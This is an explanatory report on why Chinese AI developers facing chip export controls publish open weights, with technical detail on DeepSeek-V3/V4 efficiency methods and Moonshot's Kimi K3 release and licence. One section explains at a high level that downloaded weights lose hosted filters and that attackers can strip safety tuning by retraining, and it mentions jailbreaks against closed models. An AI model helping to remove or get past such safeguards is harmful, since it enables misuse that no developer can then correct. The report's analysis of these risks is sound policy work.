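# Why compute-constrained developers release open weights and what that does to safety

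## Open weights, chip shortages and safety tuning explained

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Many of the strongest now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). These companies have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, partly because the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The leading American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access to the models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) calls it an open question whether the Chinese approach reflects strategic preference or adaptation to necessity. The answer matters for safety as well as trade,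 because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its means of controlling what people do with the model. If chip shortages push developers towards publishing, export controls may affect safety in ways largely unrelated to who wins a technology race.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists of a design, which fixes a long sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers those calculations use. During training, an algorithm runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model can predict text and then produce it. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens the weights to billions or trillions of dials. They hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough hardware, and can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a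 little further on new examples.

Customers of a closed model can typically only send requests through an API, a hosted interface, and receive answers. The developer sees the traffic, can change the model at any time and can close an account. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options. At the most closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model, as with Google's Flamingo. Some companies offer only an app, others an API, and a few let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. More open releases offer downloadable weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and the most open also include the training data and code.

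An open-source release includes a model's weights, its training code and enough information about the data for outsiders to study how the developer made it, all under a licence with few restrictions. People often use the term more loosely for any downloadable model. Llama does not qualify as open source because Meta publishes only the code for running the model and attaches restrictive conditions. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. The distinction matters less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

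Publishing a model's weights has considerable benefits. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and keep sensitive data there, and researchers who can't afford to train a large model can test one for flaws or adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect. According to Luong, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Users who hold the weights can also keep running a model if its supplier withdraws the service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that this is a large part of the attraction for the Chinese state, whose ministries and armed forces can run such models offline on classified data.

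### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to answer users afterwards. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text, and inference takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. If a model uses only some of its weights at a time, only those count. Training therefore takes a very large amount of compute once, while the total compute used for inference keeps growing with the number of customers.

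A company that lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants its model has a direct reason to release the weights. When Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand forced it to stop taking new subscriptions within three days, but it still went ahead with plans to release the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that once the weights are public, cloud companies elsewhere can host the model on chips they have already paid for. Moonshot loses some sales to those hosts but gains users it could not have served.

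A shortage of training compute is a less direct reason to release open weights. In 2025, the largest American training run that Luong lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirty-third as much. A developer that cannot match such runs can publish its model and let outsiders test and improve it. Cheung and Wang interpret Beijing's support for open weights this way. They add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they hold, which might eventually ease the shortage. But rivals can also use whatever outsiders discover, including American companies with more chips to exploit it, so it is less clear that publishing keeps the benefit at home.

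### The American chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on certain advanced chips, and a year later it tightened and widened them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes the first controls and the launch of ChatGPT as two shocks to Chinese developers in autumn 2022. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, responded to the controls with the H20, a chip that complied with the limits and sold well in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the department began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

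In December 2025 the United States approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, The News reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes export records, released by a House committee, that cover licences from December 2025 to May 2026, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped". One obstacle to delivery was that the two governments had set conflicting conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. By 18 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite holding American approval, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

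American rules still generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres elsewhere, but a new rule targeted this practice in the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the controls through remote computing in third countries. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes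 qualifying American-owned customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that officials want to hinder companies with headquarters or parents in the embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips.

These controls apply to hardware. In January 2025, the Commerce Department also tried to control weights, with a rule that would have required licences worldwide for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect.

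### How large the gap is

The most quoted figure, 5% of American compute, comes from remarks attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Cheung and Wang, citing a text posted on GitHub, write that Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American compute and was two years behind. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes of an investor meeting, which instead say that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their computing power. One-twentieth is 5%, so both versions may come from a single remark about either China or DeepSeek. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, also describe the comments only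 as "widely attributed" to him.

Independent estimates suggest a similar but somewhat smaller gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%, about fourteen times as much. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. A separate Epoch AI study estimates that the smuggled chips are equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world total, so including it would raise China's share to roughly 8%. An October 2026 count on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to track where chips ended up instead of who owns them. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and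 about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one.

Spending differs almost as much. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, which she defines as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud. Bank of America put China's total at $98 billion, which would cut the ratio from about nine to one to less than four to one. The estimates are too far apart to support a single ratio, but Chinese developers are at a large disadvantage under either one.

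Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls explain only part of the shortage. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia hardware, and according to the minutes, Liang also cited China's lower investment. He reportedly said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the largest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

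### What a download leaves behind

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The main one is safety tuning, the part of post-training (the training that follows the first large pass over text) in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests or limit its help with them. System-level safeguards operate around a hosted model and include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans. Developers increasingly combine the two so that one layer can catch what the other misses.

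Downloading a model's weights doesn't include the developer's system-level safeguards. A company that hosts the model for its own customers can build new filters, but a person running it privately has no reason to. Safety tuning is part of the weights, so the new owner can alter it. To misuse a closed model, an attacker must usually find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals, while the developer watches and can respond. With downloaded weights, the attacker can remove the refusals, for instance by retraining the model on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past the safeguards on closed models at a high rate. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once.

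Releasing weights is also irreversible. Hugging Face or GitHub can remove a model, which will stop many casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A model that helps no more than last year's downloadable models or a good search engine adds little risk, even if someone removes all its refusals. In July 2026, an engineer at Zhipu made the related argument to Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run China's largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the compute, has better models anyway.

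One weakness of the measure is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten successive releases raises expected harm by 5% over the previous level. Each developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but by the tenth release the total has risen by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation and add that marginal risk is hard to estimate.

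### Four claims about scarcity and safety

The common account of Chinese open releases links four claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the next. The first is that scarcity leads to efficient methods. Liang seems to believe this. In an unofficial translation of the investor meeting in The Lowdown, a newsletter, he says Chinese developers have a cost advantage because American companies have never needed to develop the same skill. However, companies with plenty of chips also gain from cheaper training, so supporting the claim requires examples of methods that engineers devised to get around particular limits. DeepSeek's technical reports are useful evidence because they describe such methods.

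Chan thinks limited compute makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Meta faced no export controls when it released Llama in 2023, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed even though it faces the same controls as its Chinese competitors. Developers may also release models openly to gain reputation and trust. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, has said that a Chinese company must publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

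Such releases could plausibly carry less safety tuning because post-training depends on expensive examples that people write or label by hand. In the same translation, Liang says DeepSeek cannot pay for high-quality labelling on the American scale. But he was talking about capability, and safety tuning may take too little money or compute for a shortage of either to explain its absence. Only tests of the published models can show how much safety tuning they have had.

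Whether open releases widen misuse depends partly on those results and partly on timing. If anyone can remove the safety tuning cheaply, a carefully tuned model may be nearly as useful to a determined attacker as a carelessly tuned one. The number of months between a closed model reaching a dangerous level of capability and a downloadable model reaching it then matters more.

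## DeepSeek: training with fewer chips and publishing the result

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. In December 2024 the company published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and a detailed account of how it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first export controls, and the tighter rules of October 2023 ended its sale there. The H800 does the arithmetic used in AI about as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere, but the links between chips in the same machine run at less than half the speed. V3 is therefore a good case for separating methods that compensate for the slower links from methods that would save money on any chip.

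### A mixture of experts

Most of a language model's weights sit in blocks that process each token separately. A dense model uses all of these weights for every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

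A typical V3 layer has 256 selectable experts and one shared expert that every token uses. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. It weights their outputs by score and adds them to the shared expert's output. The parameter counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) imply about 44 million weights per expert, so a token uses roughly 400 million of a layer's 11.3 billion expert weights.

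Different experts sit on different chips. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips have to wait for its chip to finish. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gives each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the layer chooses. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

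The rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token gives the compute for V3's main training run:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion weights would have needed about 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text, eighteen times as much as V3. This overstates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably also have performed better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that performed about as well as V3 or somewhat worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) on H100s, about eleven times the 2.788 million that V3 took on H800s.

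Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses. The ratio of their GPU hours is also about eleven, and Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture of experts can account for nearly all the difference in GPU hours. A mixture of experts is harder to spread across many machines, but DeepSeek's other training methods kept its H800s about as productive as Meta's H100s.

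Google researchers built GShard, an earlier mixture-of-experts system, before the export controls existed and without a comparable shortage of chips, so the basic idea did not come from scarcity.

### Compressed memory and 8-bit arithmetic

A language model uses the earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid repeating work, it stores a key and a value for each token in each layer. The key helps determine how relevant that token is, and the value holds the information to take from it. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users, and it can fill a chip's memory while the chip still has arithmetic capacity to spare.

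V3 shrinks the cache with multi-head latent attention, a method from DeepSeek's previous model, V2. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token, h, by a matrix that reduces it to a much shorter vector, c. It stores c and recovers the keys and values with two other learned matrices:

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

A small extra key records the token's position. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, puts the method's memory use at 5–13% of the standard method's. Most of the benefit comes when the model is serving users, so the method eases a shortage of inference compute more than a shortage of training compute.

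Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its large matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed and also saves memory. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so the software must rescale the numbers to fit. If one scale covers a large group, a single extreme value can shrink the ordinary ones almost to zero. To limit this, DeepSeek uses a separate scale for every 128 activations (the intermediate results for a token) and for every 128-by-128 block of weights.

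The H800 chip introduces another error because its fast arithmetic units keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products in an 8-bit matrix multiplication. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, DeepSeek's engineers found errors of up to nearly 2%. To solve this, they moved the running total into 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the choice of experts, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

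Training in 8-bit saves chips, but it does not address a limit that export controls created. The H100 has essentially the same arithmetic units as the H800, so an American developer could gain just as much from it.

### Scheduling around slow links

DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight machines. Each token's data had to travel to the experts chosen for it and back. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

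On DeepSeek's cluster, NVLink connected the chips inside each machine at 160 gigabytes per second, and InfiniBand connected the machines at 50. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines. The token's data crosses InfiniBand once for each machine, then moves over NVLink to the right experts. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, a token could reach an average of 3.2 experts per machine before NVLink added any delay. That allows about 13 experts across four machines, more than the eight V3 uses for each token.

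DualPipe, a scheduling method, overlaps most of the remaining communication with computation. Training alternates between forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, and backward passes, which calculate how to change the weights. DualPipe divides both into pieces and pairs them, so a chip can compute part of one pass while data for the other is in transit. It also feeds work into the chain of machines from both ends, which leaves fewer chips idle. But it requires the cluster to hold two copies of the weights, and it reserves 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

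The engineers also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Tensor parallelism requires those chips to constantly exchange results, usually over NVLink, the link that Nvidia slowed for China. Avoiding it is the clearest sign of the export controls in V3's design. The four-machine limit also suits the H800's particular ratio of link speeds. But InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second was common in American H100 clusters too, so any developer training such a large mixture of experts would have had a reason to build something like DualPipe.

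### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's main training run took 2.664 million GPU hours, about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek used another 119,000 hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million.

This figure is the price of renting chips for the final runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits salaries, and the assumed rent is little guide to what DeepSeek spent on its own hardware. The figure also appears to exclude the cost of developing R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

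Outsiders have disagreed about how much hardware DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk cites a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that the company had access to more than 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Zhang reports that the minutes of the 2026 investor meeting put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of only about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Either Patel's guess was much too high or the minutes are incomplete.

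*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubted V3's training figures. The figures are at least plausible, because they don't require the chips to have run unusually fast. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million GPU hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

Post-training accounted for less than 0.2% of V3's GPU hours, so a chip shortage is a poor explanation for any lack of safety tuning.

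### Reinforcement learning and distillation

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It is the same size as V3 but writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes R1's reasoning as on par with that of OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024. DeepSeek developed this ability largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A simple program can check the answer to many mathematics problems, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy.

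DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to the same question. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the training software compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the others. A common alternative trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well each attempt should do. Using the group average instead saves memory and compute.

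Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can save more compute. Those answers supply good lines of reasoning immediately, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning may need a huge number of attempts to find one. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek tested both approaches on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition after training on R1's outputs, compared with 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

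American companies have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek using outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic also argued that models built this way were unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards.

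DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. The company wrote that it had not intentionally trained V3's base model on OpenAI outputs. It acknowledged that some web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

Even if the accusations are correct, distillation explains little of V3's low pre-training cost. At 10,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges would equal about 0.01% of the text used to train V3. Copied answers would matter much more in post-training, where a small number of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. Distillation could therefore explain part of what DeepSeek's models can do, but most of the saving in GPU hours would still come from the mixture of experts.

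### V4 and Huawei's chips

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that use an even smaller share of their weights for each token. The last column applies the same rule of thumb as before and leaves out the compute used for attention.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
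| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, but only around a fiftieth of Luong's figure for Grok 4. V4-Flash took less compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks.

The largest architectural change is in how V4 handles long texts. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. V4 alternates between two methods that need less computation, both summarised in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026). Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries for a small group of tokens into one, then reads only the most relevant merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges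 far more tokens into each entry but reads all the entries. If the first method merged four tokens at a time, for instance, a text of a million tokens would leave 250,000 entries, and the model would read a small selection of them.

At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation V3.2 uses for each new token and 10% of the cache. These savings are most useful for agents, which may process very long records of their own earlier steps.

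V4 also passes several parallel streams of information between layers. It mixes them using matrices with no negative entries, whose rows and columns each sum to one. These matrices cannot amplify the signal, however many layers it crosses, which prevents a kind of instability that DeepSeek's engineers had often seen in large training runs. The engineers also stored the experts' weights in 4-bit form, which saves memory now and could speed up arithmetic on future chips. They dropped V3's limit on how many machines a token could reach. The limit now looks like a workaround for one cluster that became unnecessary once DeepSeek had redesigned how it divided the work.

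Software is a major obstacle to replacing Nvidia's chips. Each of a model's operations needs a low-level program, and most such programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. For V4, DeepSeek used TileLang, a higher-level language that makes these programs quicker to write and easier to adapt to other hardware. Zhang reports from the minutes that DeepSeek is working with Huawei to optimise its models for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that using TileLang reduces performance by only 1–2%.

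Chip supply is a tighter limit. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes, reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. According to the minutes, Liang considered these equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips, too few to train DeepSeek's next generation of models. He reportedly said DeepSeek could obtain some "noncompliant chips" and was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware ecosystem.

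Published weights extend that support to chipmakers that have no agreement with DeepSeek. Their engineers can run the model, compare its outputs with those from an Nvidia chip and find the operations that run slowly. Customers can then try the chip on a model they already use.

### Liang's reasons for publishing

In the 2024 interview, Liang called open source a cultural choice more than a commercial one. He said it earned DeepSeek respect and gave engineers a sense of accomplishment when others followed their work. He also thought secrecy offered only temporary protection, since OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. He believed DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved away from open release, he replied, "We will not change to closed source."

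Openness may help DeepSeek recruit researchers who want to publish, but Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes Liang as saying that the best people come to solve the world's hardest problems. Closed American laboratories can also offer such problems.

Liang also wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models while his own staff concentrated on research. He connected this to hardware, saying many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a supporting technical community and had only second-hand information. Of the reasons he gave in 2024, this one is most clearly connected to the chip shortage.

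The 2026 investor remarks also include a business argument. DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host them without paying DeepSeek. According to the minutes, Liang sets API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months, and he believes other hosts cannot make money at those prices. He reportedly conceded that publishing would hurt a company that wanted a much larger profit margin. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he says selling API access could support a listed company even if technical progress stopped.

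In a February 2025 analysis cited by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek calculated that R1's daily API revenue was $562,027, with a profit equal to 545% of costs. These figures were theoretical because DeepSeek had priced all its traffic at R1's full rate, although some of its services were free and others were cheaper. The analysis still suggests that a company can publish a model's weights and charge well above the cost of running it.

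The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports from the same unconfirmed transcript that DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open. Fan and Li provide some separate support for this, reporting that Liang promised investors in at least one meeting that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models while pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour discussion. Liang does not address what a stranger might do with the weights in any of his reasons for publishing them.

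### Efficiency without publication

A shortage of chips is a good explanation for DeepSeek's interest in efficiency. In 2024 Liang estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much compute as the international leaders, a factor of two because their model designs and training methods were weaker and another factor of two because they used data less efficiently. DeepSeek was trying to close that gap. He said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. The minutes contain a similar argument, that greater efficiency lets DeepSeek train a larger model on the chips it has, while a richer company can buy more.

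DeepSeek could have kept V3 closed and saved just as much compute, because the mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe work equally well whether the weights are public or private.

Efficiency may still have made publishing less risky commercially for DeepSeek, because a company that can run its model at a lower cost than anyone else has less to fear from other hosts. Liang reportedly said that large companies would struggle to match DeepSeek's costs even when they understood its methods, because doing so takes a lot of engineering. He also says he wants outsiders to learn to run the models well, which could shrink this advantage.

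DeepSeek's main reason for publishing does not seem to have been a shortage of chips for serving customers. According to the minutes, Liang expected the company's sales to businesses to be limited more by demand than by computing power.

DeepSeek has a stronger reason, connected to chip scarcity, to release its weights: doing so supports Chinese chips. But DeepSeek could instead share the weights with Huawei under a private agreement. Support for Chinese chips therefore explains a public release only if DeepSeek also wants to help smaller chipmakers and their customers, or wants the respect and outside development that Liang described in 2024.

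DeepSeek's history cannot show whether a shortage of chips is the main reason it publishes its models, because the company has worked under export controls since it began. Its recent fundraising may provide a partial test. DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first round, and according to the minutes, Liang said he would spend the money on chips as fast as he could find them at a reasonable price. If DeepSeek keeps publishing its best models after its computing power has grown several times over, the shortage will look less likely to be the main reason.

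## Kimi K3: releasing weights when the developer cannot serve demand

DeepSeek's founder reportedly expected weak demand to limit its sales to businesses more than a lack of computing power would. Moonshot AI, an Alibaba-backed Beijing company that Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, had the opposite problem in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded what it could serve. Moonshot published K3's weights eight days after it began turning new subscribers away, so K3 looks at first like the clearest case of a chip shortage leading to an open release.

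### From launch to release

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own apps and API. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. In the company's own tests, K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

On 19 July Moonshot stopped accepting new retail subscribers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20): Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions* (2026) reports that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's projections and were nearing the limits of its computing clusters. The company said it would devote its capacity to current subscribers and reopen gradually as it added more. The headline of DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) presumably means 70% of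 total revenue. If so, the pause on new retail subscriptions did not affect Moonshot's main source of income. On 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Moonshot published the weights with a technical report and key parts of the infrastructure it had used for training.

Moonshot had already promised in the launch announcement to release the weights by 27 July, so the overload that weekend cannot explain the decision to publish. But Moonshot may well have expected a shortage. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that API capacity tightened quickly after an earlier release that year, and that some business customers offered spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars and prepaid guarantees to secure priority.

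According to the blog Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones. A shortage of chips may have given Moonshot a reason to continue this policy, but it doesn't seem to have been the original reason.

The shortage is more clearly connected to Moonshot's research. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot estimates that K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. (Xinhua gives the gain as 250%, but 2.5 times is an increase of 150%.) Footnotes to the launch announcement show that Moonshot ran one benchmark on Nvidia's export-compliant H20s, although the official version uses H100s. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models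 by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, a much newer chip covered by export controls.

### How outside servers help Moonshot

Kyle Chan described outside hosts to Scientific American and noted that Moonshot could keep selling subscriptions and API access alongside them. Those hosts were ready on the first day. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

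A simple model shows why a developer with too few chips might welcome these hosts:

revenue = p × C + s × p × H

Here p is the price per token, C is the number of tokens Moonshot can serve, H is the number that other companies serve, and s is the share of their revenue that they pay to Moonshot. While Moonshot has a waiting list, a customer who leaves for another host frees capacity for someone on the list, so C stays at its maximum. Publishing the weights therefore costs Moonshot little, even if s is zero. If s is 30%, Moonshot earns $4.50 on each million output tokens that another host serves at K3's full price.

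Once Moonshot has spare chips, it can earn less when customers move to other hosts. Suppose serving $100 worth of tokens costs Moonshot $40. It makes $60 if it serves the customer itself, but only $30 if the customer moves to a host that pays it a 30% share of revenue. At that share, Moonshot earns more by serving customers itself whenever its costs are below 70% of the price. A company that releases weights mainly because it lacks the chips to serve customers should therefore become less willing to release them as it acquires more chips.

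A compute shortage explains why Moonshot needs outside hosts better than it explains why Moonshot publishes the weights. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds without publishing the weights, and Moonshot could try to negotiate similar private licences. But a young Chinese company would have more trouble persuading American customers to trust a closed model, as Zhipu's Li Zixuan suggested about the API market. Publishing the weights lets those customers test the model first and run it where Moonshot cannot see their data. Interconnected credits earlier open releases with making Moonshot known in the United States, mainly among programmers who found its models effective and cheap.

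### What the licence recovers

In July 2025 Moonshot gave K2 a licence almost as permissive as DeepSeek's, but very large commercial products had to display the model's name. Moonshot kept a version of that condition for K3 and added a more important one for companies that sell access to the model.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires a separate agreement with any "Model as a Service" business that, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, including revenue unrelated to K3. A "Model as a Service" business is one that gives customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data, typically through an API. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

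Companies of any size can still use K3 internally without paying. They can also build it into a specific feature of a product without a hosting agreement, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to customers who use the model through one of Moonshot's certified hosting partners.

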